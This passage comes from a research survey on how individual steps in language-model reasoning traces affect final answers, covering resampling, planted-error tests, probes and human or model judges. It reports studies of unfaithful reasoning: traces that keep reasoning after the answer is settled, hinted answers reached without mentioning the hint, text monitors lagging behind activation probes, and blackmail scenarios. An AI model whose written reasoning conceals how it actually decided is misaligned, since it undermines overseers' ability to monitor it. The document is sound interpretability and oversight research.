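Here $q_k$ is the quality of the $k$-th idea, and $\delta_k$ is its distance from the most similar idea before it, or 1 for the first idea. The constant $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later ideas. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a set of three ideas of quality 4 scores about 4.1 if they are near copies, at a distance of 0.02, and about 10.8 if they are fully distinct, at a distance of 1. A step that prompted the model to look for different kinds of idea would therefore more than double the score without improving any idea. Wadhwa and colleagues use the measure to compare models and prompts, but it would work equally well as $R$.

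### Later actions

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching, opening files and editing them. Even if the final product is hard to judge, one can count how often a step leads to a particular action. This can reveal influence that isn't visible in the final text. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step may have almost no direct effect on the final decision but a large total effect, because it changed the action taken at a later step.

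In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), an agent has to fix a precision bug in a scientific library. At its third turn it reads the test file, and it later changes one line and passes a hidden set of tests. In an alternative run, it opens the documentation at that turn instead, never finds the right tolerance and fails. The method credits the decision to read the test file with an advantage of $1 - 0 = 1$. But *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* warns that one pair of runs doesn't establish what caused the success. If both choices led to success half the time, a single pair would give this result one time in four.

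*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned to the agent and replays the run from that point, repeating this for each document at each search step. A document's usefulness measured outside the run did not predict its causal effect within it.

Using an agent's actions as the outcome measure can be misleading if several actions lead to the same result. For example, a step may switch an agent from one search phrase to another that finds the same documents. The action has changed completely, but the report the agent writes from those documents may stay the same.

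Even when success is clearly defined, resampling a decisive mistake may not improve the outcome. *PivotOPD* (2026) counts a turn as pivotal if the action takes the agent further from completing its task or makes the task unsolvable. Of 262 failed runs by three Qwen models, 155 contained such a turn. For the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, resampling the first pivotal turn led to success in 6.9% of replays, compared with 8.2% without any intervention, a difference well within the margin of error. The model probably often repeated the mistake or made another one later. These turns matter in the sense that a better action was available, but the alternatives the model sampled were no better on average.

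Judging the outcomes of many alternative runs can be a lot of work, especially if people have to read them. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) addresses the case where a researcher observes only a fraction of the outcomes. If those outcomes aren't representative, a decision may look important only because of which runs the researcher chose to judge.

### Later steps and recurring ideas

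The outcome can also be a later step in the trace, which requires no judgement of the final output. Bogdan and colleagues used this measure in mathematics. In the policy brief, one could measure how much an early step about revenue raises the chance of a later step about public opposition. This shows how the model organises its work, but a step can score highly without affecting the final output, as in mathematics.

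Recognizing when a step recurs across traces requires grouping steps by meaning. Macar and colleagues did this across many traces for their résumé experiment. In 2026, researchers extended the approach by sampling 1,000 traces for one prompt and cutting them into short pieces. They grouped pieces with similar meanings using an embedding model and used a language model to sort borderline cases. They then represented each trace as a path through a graph of recurring ideas.

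Their first version merged any two groups that looked similar, so a chain of small differences could put unrelated ideas into one group. They fixed this by requiring each piece to resemble all the others in its group. To test the graph, they used it to predict how often a partial trace would lead to a correct answer. On six puzzles, the graph predicted this about as well as a strong language model that had seen 20 of the traces, though neither did very well.

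A coarser version of the method labels the model's strategy. In many traces for the earlier question about the hexadecimal number 66666, the model switched several times between converting to decimal and counting bits digit by digit.

All of the test puzzles had correct answers, but the grouping doesn't need them. It could show, for instance, that most traces for a policy brief mention revenue. One would still have to resample to find out whether mentioning revenue changes the brief, because the traces that mention it may already have been likely to recommend a congestion charge.

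### What writing traces contain

Traces for writing tasks look quite different from those for mathematics. Liu and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet label patterns of thinking in traces from Qwen and DeepSeek models, using five categories from earlier work. On WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, the models mostly set subgoals, a form of planning, and rarely verified their work or backtracked. Verification and backtracking were common on mathematics problems, where Claude labelled them as important for reaching the right answer.

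Thinking before answering helped one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model much less with writing than with math. Its score rose from 78.2 to 79.1 on WritingBench, but from 24.6 to 73.9 on AIME 2025. A small average gain doesn't rule out pivotal steps, since some steps could improve a text while others make it worse.

The step types from mathematics don't suit such traces well. Choosing a narrator, deciding on a tone and outlining an argument would all count as planning, while the category for arithmetic would be almost empty. There is also a mathematical limit on what a comparison of types can show. If a share $q$ of all steps belongs to one type, and no step has negative importance, then

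$$\text{average importance of the type} \le \frac{\text{average importance of all steps}}{q}$$

In Bogdan and colleagues' mathematics traces, planning made up 15.5% of sentences, so planning sentences could be, on average, up to 6.5 times as important as the average sentence. If planning made up 80% of a writing trace, that limit would fall to 1.25 times. Planning would then seem unremarkable even if a few planning steps determined the whole text. A useful set of sentence types for writing would have to divide planning more finely, perhaps into decisions about content, structure, audience and style.

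Verification can matter in writing traces even though it is rare there. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on traces in which the model finds problems in a draft and revises it, and its WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 80.7. Ordinary distillation (training on another model's outputs) raised it to 78.8, so reflection and revision may account for only about two points of the gain. Further training that rewarded useful reflections brought the score to 83.8.

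*OPERA* (2026) tested the reverse by training on traces with the words that mark reflection removed. The WritingBench score fell from 76.6 to 71.7. Both results show what happens when training makes a type of step more or less common, but they don't show that any particular reflection in a trace changed the text that followed.

### Free-form answers about images

The final answer can be a poor place to look for signs of uncertainty, even if the question has a correct answer. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) measured entropy in models that answer questions about images. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Singal averaged it separately over the trace and the answer, then used AUROC to test how well each average predicted mistakes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right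 one, so guessing would give 0.5.

In a pilot with one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the results depended on the type of answer.

| Type of answer | Number of questions | AUROC, answer entropy | AUROC, trace entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 99 | 0.668 | 0.739 |
| Number | 77 | 0.682 | 0.676 |
| Free-form | 97 | 0.467 | 0.733 |

For free-form answers, trace entropy predicted mistakes about as well as it did for yes-or-no questions, but answer entropy did no better than guessing. Answer entropy likely failed because the model had already settled on its answer while writing the trace, so the answer tokens were nearly certain. Singal found the same collapse in answer entropy on yes-or-no questions about objects in images with this model, but not with GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

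At 65% accuracy, the 97 free-form questions include only about 34 mistakes, so the margin of error is about 0.12 for answer entropy and 0.11 for trace entropy. The gap between them is still larger than expected from chance. However, Singal always had the model choose its most likely token, so ordinary sampling might give different results. The questions also had correct answers, unlike essay prompts, and predicting mistakes is different from finding the steps that caused them.

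### Direct tests of steps in open-ended work

Nobody seems to have published a test that replaces single steps in the reasoning trace for an essay or a story and measures the effect on the finished text. The agent studies above change single decisions, but mostly in tasks where success can be checked. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* suggests that models may patch a story instead of replanning it when instructions arrive a few at a time, but it leaves for future work experiments that make the model replan.

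The closest test without a single right answer comes from Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, more than 99% of answers included an expected item (Einstein in this example). They then inserted a thought into the trace telling the model to leave that item out, giving either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one. They used 50 questions and sampled 100 answers per model for each version.

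DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected item in 26% of its answers after the absurd reason and in 44% after the plausible one. The two Qwen models included it in between 7% and 14%. So text in a trace can strongly affect an answer that is a matter of opinion. But the inserted thought is effectively an instruction that the model would be unlikely to write unprompted, so the experiment can't show which of the model's own steps normally put Einstein on the list. It also tracks only one item, so it would miss changes to the other four.

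For research reports, *Thomson* (2026) already uses much of what a causal test would need. Experts write a research question and a rubric listing what a good report should contain. An agent plans, searches and writes the report. The researchers also generate alternative completions from chosen decision points and use them for training. To measure the importance of a decision, one could generate many full reports from just before and just after it and score them against the rubric.

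## Written steps that do not affect the answer

Much of a reasoning trace does not affect the final answer. A model may write out a calculation and then not use the result, or its answer may be fixed early while the trace still reads as if the question were open. Researchers test for this by inserting errors into the trace or by checking what the model would answer before the trace ends. The share of steps that do not affect the answer varies greatly between benchmarks, and it is easy to misjudge why.

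### Planting an error

Jia and Mu corrupt one step of a trace and have the model continue from it, using only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. In one of their examples, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, which makes 8. The corrupted step has her buying 7, which makes 12. The model can respond in three ways:

- It ignores the error and carries on with 8 apples.
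- It corrects the error, for instance by remarking that the problem says 3 and not 7.
- It follows the error and answers 12.

Only following the error shows that the step was load-bearing.

The study used seven kinds of corruption. Two are numerical and were applied to GSM8K traces: changing a number, and swapping an operator such as plus for minus. The other five are textual and were applied to traces for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH): confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right answer, reversing a conclusion, adding a misleading analogy, and denying a factual premise. The study inserted each corruption a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace. Gemma-2-9B-IT produced 21,238 usable continuations.

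A language model helped to sort the continuations. Among those that did not follow the error, the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four wordings of its prompt. The number that followed the error was the same under all four wordings, because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong. The rates below therefore all measure how often continuations followed the error.

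Gemma followed early errors more often than late ones. It followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through, 27.4% of those at the halfway point and 22.5% of those at three quarters. This is partly because more steps come after an early error and can build on it. Gemma followed 19.7% of errors with one or two steps remaining and 41.0% of those with nine or more.

### The difficulty gradient

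The table shows how often each of three models followed the error, with the model's normal accuracy on the benchmark in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

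Jia and Mu conclude that reasoning traces go from not affecting the answer to affecting it as a task gets harder for the model. Using resampling, Du and colleagues similarly found that harder mathematics benchmarks have more traces with a consequential step.

The gradient is weaker in the DeepSeek model, which its developers trained specifically for reasoning. Its three results still fall in the expected order, since it was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K and followed fewer errors there. Jia and Mu cite the same difference in errors followed as evidence that the results don't follow the order of its accuracy. The model's results are hard to compare with the other models' because it writes a long thinking section before a numbered solution, and the errors went into the solution. By then it had done most of its reasoning, so the low rates may be due as much to where the errors went as to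 how the model was trained.

Accuracy doesn't explain all the differences in the table. Three of the results come from models with an accuracy between 52% and 58%, yet these models followed 2.7%, 12.4% and 40.9% of errors. The results differ in model, benchmark and, in one case, kind of error, so the cause of the spread is unclear, but it isn't difficulty alone. Llama's results support Jia and Mu's view, because the model was about equally accurate on MMLU and BBH and followed about the same share of errors on both.

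Gemma's 40.9% rate of following the error on BBH is probably too high. Two annotators checked 35 BBH continuations that an automatic rule had counted as following the error. In 14 of them, the model had ignored the error and answered correctly, but the program that extracts answers had misread the output, usually by picking up a stray letter "A". If the same proportion of all such BBH labels were wrong, the rate would fall to about 25%, just above the 22.3% for MMLU, where the annotators confirmed every such label they checked. A small random sample gave similar rates of 24% for BBH and 15% for MMLU. The extraction mistakes occurred on subtasks whose answers are words or option letters, and the four subtasks with the highest rates of following the error (72% to 97%) are all of this kind.

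Jia and Mu consider the differences within MMLU their cleanest evidence. All MMLU questions have the same four-option format and received the same five corruptions, yet Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 52.2% in college mathematics. It answered 93% of the psychology questions correctly and 36% of the mathematics questions. The shared format can't explain the difference in how often Gemma followed errors, but subject matter could. Abstract algebra and formal logic are also among the subjects where it followed errors most often, while psychology, government and geography are among those where it did so least. A trace could matter more in algebra because algebra is hard for Gemma, or because it requires intermediate results that the model has to write down.

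### What the 98.8% figure measures

In the original data, numerical errors appear only on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, so the low rate there could mean that the task is easy or that numerical errors are easy to ignore. Jia and Mu therefore put text errors into GSM8K traces and numerical errors into harder ones, including three BBH subtasks that involve computation.

| Task | Numerical errors followed | Text errors followed |
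| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Multistep arithmetic (BBH) | 64.5% | 18.6% |
| Boolean expressions (BBH) | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Object counting (BBH) | 16.2% | 24.2% |

The paper emphasises the rise from 3.9% to 64.5%, a factor of 16. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 3.9% includes swapped operators, which Gemma followed only 2.6% of the time. For number changes of the same size, Gemma followed 5.9–8.6% on GSM8K and 64.5–68.1% on multistep arithmetic, a factor of 7 to 11. Adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as more than doubling it.

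They then fitted a logistic regression to all 28,584 continuations:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{follow})}{1-P(\text{follow})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{type} + \beta_2\,\text{difficulty} + \beta_3\,(\text{type}\times\text{difficulty})$$

Here "type" is numerical or textual, and "difficulty" has four levels: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BBH, and multistep arithmetic. Deviance measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes, and each added term reduces it. Adding type reduced it by 29.4, adding difficulty by a further 3,567.0 and adding the interaction by 13.8. Difficulty's share of the total reduction is

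$$\frac{3567.0}{29.4+3567.0+13.8} \approx 98.8\%$$

Shares computed in sequence can depend on the order of the terms, because the first term's share includes any overlap with the second. The order isn't a serious problem here. When difficulty is entered first, its share is 96.7%, and type's share rises from 0.8% to 2.9%.

The definition of difficulty is a bigger problem because its levels are really the names of benchmarks. The estimated effect of difficulty therefore includes the effects of everything else that differs between them, such as subject matter and answer format. The top level also contains only numerical errors, so the text errors on multistep arithmetic must be in a lower level, even though they concern the same kind of problem. On that subtask, Gemma followed numerical errors 46 percentage points more often than text errors, and the regression attributes this gap to difficulty.

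Putting all of BBH in one level removes that fault, and difficulty's share is still 97.1%. The share stays high largely because about 86% of the continuations have text errors, so most of the data can only show differences between benchmarks. The regression also treats the five kinds of text error as one type. On MMLU, Gemma followed a confident wrong assertion 31.0% of the time and a denied premise only 8.5% of the time, a wider gap than the one between MMLU and BBH.

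The 98.8% is also a share of what the regression explains, not of all the variation in whether Gemma followed an error. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the regression explains only about 11% of the total deviance.

In the table of computational tasks, moving from GSM8K to any of the BBH subtasks raises the rate by 12 to 18 points for every type of error, except for numerical errors on multistep arithmetic, where the rate jumps to 64.5%. That jump occurs only when the task is hard and the error is in the computation itself. Jia and Mu give a similar explanation, that a wrong number corrupts an arithmetic problem but is off-topic in a logic problem. The regression hides this large interaction because only 939 of the 28,584 continuations are in the cell that shows it.

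So the study supports an effect of difficulty, but not a ratio of 98.8 to 0.8. Its result for multistep arithmetic also shows that written steps can affect the answer in arithmetic, whereas comparing only the 3.9% for GSM8K with the 40.9% for BBH could wrongly suggest that they matter only in verbal reasoning.

Every question in these benchmarks has a correct answer, so none of them is open-ended. On a court case, one would have to measure how often the verdict changes after a corrupted step, instead of how often the answer is wrong, and compare that with how often it changes when the model continues from an uncorrupted step. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the verdict could change often even without corruption. It's also unclear what would count as an error in the plan for a short story.

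### Errors that the model would not have written

A common objection to such tests is that the planted text is unnatural. One of Jia and Mu's corruptions is the claim that the answer is clearly the Golgi apparatus because cells produce most of their energy there. A model may ignore this claim because the original step didn't matter, or because the planted sentence was too odd to influence it. In the second case, the test understates how much the reasoning trace affects the answer.

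Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into blackmail traces. They compared sentences from different sources and repeated the test in a whistleblowing scenario. The table shows how often an inserted sentence had no effect on the text that followed it.

| Origin of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% |
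| From another model's trace | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| From the same model in another context | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Resampled at that point in the trace | 11.4% | 7.1% |

The model ignored sentences it had written in other contexts about as often as sentences written by others. Both handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces affected the final decision far less than resampled ones. Whether a sentence is natural therefore seems to depend more on how well it fits the preceding text than on who wrote it.

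In the earlier comparison, resampled sentences had less of an advantage over handwritten ones in mathematics than in decisions. If that holds generally, planted errors would understate the importance of steps more in decisions than in mathematics. Comparing the two kinds of task would then be misleading even if researchers used the same procedure for both.

Unnatural text can also raise the measured rate of following an error. When Jia and Mu inserted text errors into Llama's GSM8K traces, 97.7% of the continuations were empty. The inserted sentence said that the answer was definitely a particular value, and Llama treated it as the end of the solution. Jia and Mu counted these empty continuations as following the error but left them out of their main figures.

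One test of whether the errors were more than noise was based on words that occurred in the corrupted step but not in the original. On GSM8K, 37.6% of these words reappeared when the model followed the error, compared with 27.4% when it ignored the error. The difference is in the same direction on MMLU and BBH, but fewer than 4% of the words reappeared there in either case, so that evidence is weak.

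The main defence of testing models with steps they didn't write is that deployed models often receive such steps, such as the output of a tool, a retrieved document or another agent's reasoning. This is a good reason to run the test. The test shows what happens when a wrong search result enters a trace, but not which of the model's own steps decided its answer. To find that out, one could resample until the model makes a mistake of its own and let it continue from there.

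### Answers that settle early

A step can't change an answer that the model has already settled on. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call a trace performative if the model keeps writing out reasoning without revealing that it is already confident in its answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), and tried three ways to predict each model's final answer from the beginning of its trace. They used a probe to read the model's activations, forced the model to answer early, and had a second language model, called the monitor, read the text and either predict the answer or say that it was too early to tell.

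On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between the average slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy. A value near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks were much closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

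The forced answers matter because a probe could in principle predict where the reasoning will lead before the model gets there. An accurate forced answer shows that the model can already give its final answer without the rest of the trace.

MMLU mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning, so the two benchmarks differ in type of task as well as difficulty. Comparing models of different sizes on the same MMLU questions helps separate these two factors. The probe could generally predict the final answer earlier for larger models, and its accuracy started near chance for the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Since the task was the same, the difference must come from how hard the questions are for each model or from some other effect of size.

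A model may have settled on an answer even when its written reasoning sounds undecided. When Boppana and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% probability to one option from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe favoured an answer that was correct for Python 2 until the model identified, at step 38, that the question was about Python 3.

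Backtracking and sudden realisations are not very reliable signs of a real change. According to the abstract of *Reasoning Theater*, they occur almost exclusively in traces where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. But in the MMLU data for DeepSeek-R1, the difference was only about twofold: they occurred in 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in the others. Boppana and colleagues also found no consistent link between when these remarks occurred and when the probe's prediction shifted.

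They also tested how much of the reasoning text could be cut. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So even the traces they regard as genuine reasoning contain a lot of text after the answer has settled.

### A step-by-step version

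Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. After each step, they converted the model's activations into a prediction of the next token, then checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 and whether the trace had stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were steps where the model's internal answer had stopped changing but the trace continued.

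Agreement varied widely between benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 4.4% on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, and 89.7% on MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark matters more than the model. However, agreement on MMLU-Pro was 89.5% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 19.3% with 14 billion and 89.7% with 32 billion. Such a large variation within one model family seems more like a quirk of the measure than a difference in reasoning.

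The measure also tracks only the correct answer. A model that gets a problem wrong may never become confident in the right answer or write it down, in which case every step counts as agreement. High agreement on a hard benchmark may therefore partly reflect mistakes. Li and colleagues say they separated results for right and wrong answers to distinguish alignment from difficulty.

Three results have been offered as evidence that the steps written after a model settles on an answer do not affect it. First, the internal answer never changed during such a step in the 314 cases examined, but this is close to true by definition, because the steps were chosen for how little the answer moved. Second, cutting the trace at such a step gave an accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step, but some advantage was to be expected, because a random step may come before the model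 has worked out the answer. The third result is the best evidence. Replacing the text of these steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, well within chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

A reasoning trace can still be useful when its final steps do not affect the answer. On the ProsQA puzzles, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 98.3% correctly, although agreement was only 32.9%. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, a written trace tended to help more where agreement was lower (a correlation of −0.42), though much of that correlation comes from ProsQA.

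### Refusing or complying

All of those questions have correct answers. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied whether reasoning models refuse or comply with requests, which is closer to a judgement task. They gave four models with 7 to 20 billion parameters a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, including harmless ones that only sounded harmful.

A probe that read the activations at the first token of the trace predicted the eventual decision with a balanced accuracy between 76.3% and 87.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy gives refusals and compliances equal weight, however common each is. The first word itself barely predicted the decision.

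The next experiment cut traces at different points and sampled eight responses from each. If a share $q$ of the responses are refusals, the variance is $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly. The smallest nonzero variance is 0.44, when one response differs from the other seven. For traces cut at 20% of their length, the average variance was below 0.2, so more than half of them must have led to eight identical decisions.

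Ri and colleagues infer that later thinking rarely changes the decision. But they appear to have sampled the responses directly from the shortened trace, much like forced answers. If so, the low variance shows only that the model responds consistently at 20%. It could still respond differently after thinking to the end, since a model that always complied at 20% and always refused at 100% would have zero variance at both points. Switching the thinking off altogether gives more direct support for the inference, because it left the majority decision unchanged for 70–97% of requests.

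They also looked at individual sentences. In 15–34% of traces, the text switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They sampled 100 responses before and after each switch and found no significant effect for 71–92% of switches. About three quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of responses already went the same way. When a switch did have a significant effect, it was nearly always in the direction the text implied.

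With 100 responses on each side, the test would miss many smaller effects, so the lack of a significant effect doesn't mean there was none. Many of the requests were also probably easy for the models to classify, and Ri and colleagues note that early decisions aren't a fault in such cases. JeaniceK and colleagues deliberately chose court cases with divided verdicts, and saw forced verdicts change sides even near the end of a trace. The two studies don't conflict, but their results reflect the researchers' choice of cases as much as judgement in general.

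Small effects can also add up, so a trace can affect the answer even if no single sentence in it is pivotal. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 MMLU questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and picked traces that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace and had the model continue. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

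### Shuffled traces

Wang and Wei's experiments with scrambled traces suggest that a model can answer correctly from a trace without following its argument from start to finish. In one pair of models, where one wrote the trace and the other answered from it, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 49.9% without a trace and 84.2% with an intact one. Shuffling the sentences reduced accuracy only to 83.5%, and even with all the words in random order it was 69.6%.

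To find out how much word order the model needs, they cut the trace into windows of $n$ words and shuffled the windows, leaving the order inside each one intact. They measured how much of the lost accuracy this restores:

$$\mathrm{GR}(n) = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(n) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{words shuffled})}{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{sentences shuffled}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{words shuffled})}$$

On MMLU-Pro, windows of two or three words restored at least half of the difference in all eight pairings. On MATH-Hard, three-word windows were enough in four pairings, and the other four required five-word windows. In one pairing that required five words, three-word windows restored 57% of the difference on MMLU-Pro but only 30% on MATH-Hard.

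Wang and Wei suggest that mathematics requires slightly longer pieces because a quantity is useful only together with its operator and the other numbers in the expression. The answer format could also contribute, since a few words may be enough to choose among listed options but not to produce a number. Testing a model on the same mathematics problems with and without options would show which matters more.

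The useful information seems to be specific to the trace and spread throughout it. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, deleting every sentence that announced the answer made little or no difference to accuracy, so the model wasn't simply copying a stated conclusion. Accuracy on these benchmarks fell smoothly as Wang and Wei removed more text from the end of the trace. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit.

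The order of steps can still matter while a model is writing them. A shuffled trace contains the results of reasoning that the first model did in order. In the base-16 example, the plan to convert the number to decimal mattered because it led the model to compute 419,430. Another model may be able to use that figure wherever it appears in the trace, without the plan. Shuffling can therefore show which text helps another model answer, but it can miss the step that determined the direction of the original reasoning.

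## Judging a step's importance from its text

The easiest way to find pivotal steps is to read the trace and mark the ones that seem to matter. A person can do this unaided, and a language model can do it with one call per step, whereas the resampling studies needed 50 or 100 rollouts per step. Reading also requires no answer key and no way of grouping outcomes, so it seems well suited to verdicts, essays and plans.

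A reader can offer an opinion about which steps matter in any trace, but the opinion alone doesn't show whether it is right. Asking more readers doesn't solve this, because they may all share the same mistaken idea of how the model reached its answer. Checking their opinions requires a measure of importance that doesn't involve reading, such as resampling.

### Human readers

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell from a trace's text which sentences influenced later ones. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 GSM8K problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the rewrite differed in meaning from the original, they concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced the later one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered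 50 questions by choosing which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one.

People asked to judge a step's importance from its text were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the most common answer was right only 40% of the time. People with a scientific background did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

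In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started to say what it should find first. The more natural choice is an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

This example also shows a limit of the test. The deletion changed which remark came next but probably didn't change the answer, because the models solved all these problems easily. People might do better at spotting the sentence that determines the answer to a harder problem.

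Researchers can also test judges on flaws they introduce themselves. *C2-Faith* (2026) alters a step in a trace, or deletes steps from the middle, and checks whether GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 detect the change. For altered steps, the right answer is known in advance. For deleted steps, the reference scores are less independent because they come from GPT-4.1, which is given the missing text but is also one of the judges under test. Detecting flaws is also different from identifying pivotal steps. Jia and Mu's planted errors often had no effect on the answer, so a judge could catch every error and still not identify which ones mattered.

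### Model judges and critics

Du and colleagues tested whether language models can pick out the steps that change the final answer. They compared the models' choices with the consequential steps they had found by resampling, using the trace's own final answer as the outcome.

The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and no extra training. Each judge received the question, the reference answer, the whole response and one step from it, and estimated that step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues also made critics by training the same four models on resampling results from five mathematics datasets.

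Accuracy would be a poor score here. Only about 2% of steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98% of the time. Du and colleagues instead ranked the steps by predicted importance and measured the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps that the flags catch. Flagging more steps from the ranking raises recall but usually lowers precision. If there are $n$ consequential steps and the $k$-th of them appears at position $r_k$ in the ranking, the area is approximately

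$$\text{area} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

Suppose 2 of 100 steps are consequential. A ranking that puts them 1st and 10th scores $(1/1 + 2/10)/2 = 0.6$, while one that puts them 10th and 50th scores $(1/10 + 2/50)/2 = 0.07$. When there are many steps, a random ranking scores about the share of steps that are consequential, which is 0.02 here.

Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To estimate what is achievable, Du and colleagues again split the 50 rollouts at each step into two halves. They ranked the steps by the advantages estimated from one half and scored this ranking against labels from the other half. The resulting score, about 0.6, is the split-half noise ceiling. A judge that knew the true advantages would probably exceed this ceiling, because advantages estimated from 25 rollouts are noisy.

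The table gives the scores on new problems from the five datasets.

| Reader | Responses | Area | Noise ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best judge (Qwen3.6-27B) | All | 0.065 | About 0.6 |
| Critics | Wrong final answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Critics | Right final answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best judge scored about one-ninth of the ceiling. On AMC 23, a set of competition problems that the critics had not trained on, it scored 0.080, about one-sixth of the ceiling there. The smallest judge did no better than a random ranking.

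The judges' performance also depended on what Du and colleagues asked them for. In another version, the judge estimated the probability of the final answer after each step, and the researchers subtracted neighbouring estimates to get the advantage. Judges of every size then performed at chance level. One likely reason is that subtraction combines the errors of both estimates. If each estimate is typically off by 0.2, and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by about 0.28, which is nearly as large as the median jump of 0.31 at a consequential step.

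Critics could still help someone who has time to inspect only a few steps. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest in wrong responses, 55–60% were consequential, close to the noise ceiling. But if 2% of steps are consequential, that short list would include only about one in seven of the consequential steps. In right responses, only 8–16% of the top 0.5% were consequential, against a ceiling of 72%.

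### What the text leaves out

In one trace for a competition geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in the problem setup at step 220 and in the coordinates of point A at step 305. The two sentences have almost the same form and purpose, but the first had no effect on the probability of the correct final answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

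The sentences differ slightly because the second names a particular point. Someone who read past step 305 would presumably see the correction, and the judges had the whole response. So the pair shows that a step's own wording can be a poor guide to its importance, but the rest of the trace may still help.

However, even a complete trace doesn't show what the model would have written without a given step. Two models could write exactly the same trace, even if one would nearly always have found the sign error a few lines later without the self-check and the other rarely would have. The self-check is pivotal only for the second model, but nobody could tell that from the text. A critic trained on a model's rollouts can learn some of that model's habits, which may be one reason training helped. Some of the missing information may also be in the model's activations, which a text judge never sees.

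Du and colleagues found that larger critics did little better than smaller ones. They suggest that the text may contain little usable information about which steps matter in correct responses. That seems plausible, but the largest critic had only 32 billion parameters and the untrained judges still improved with size, so a much stronger model might do better.

### Why wrong responses are easier

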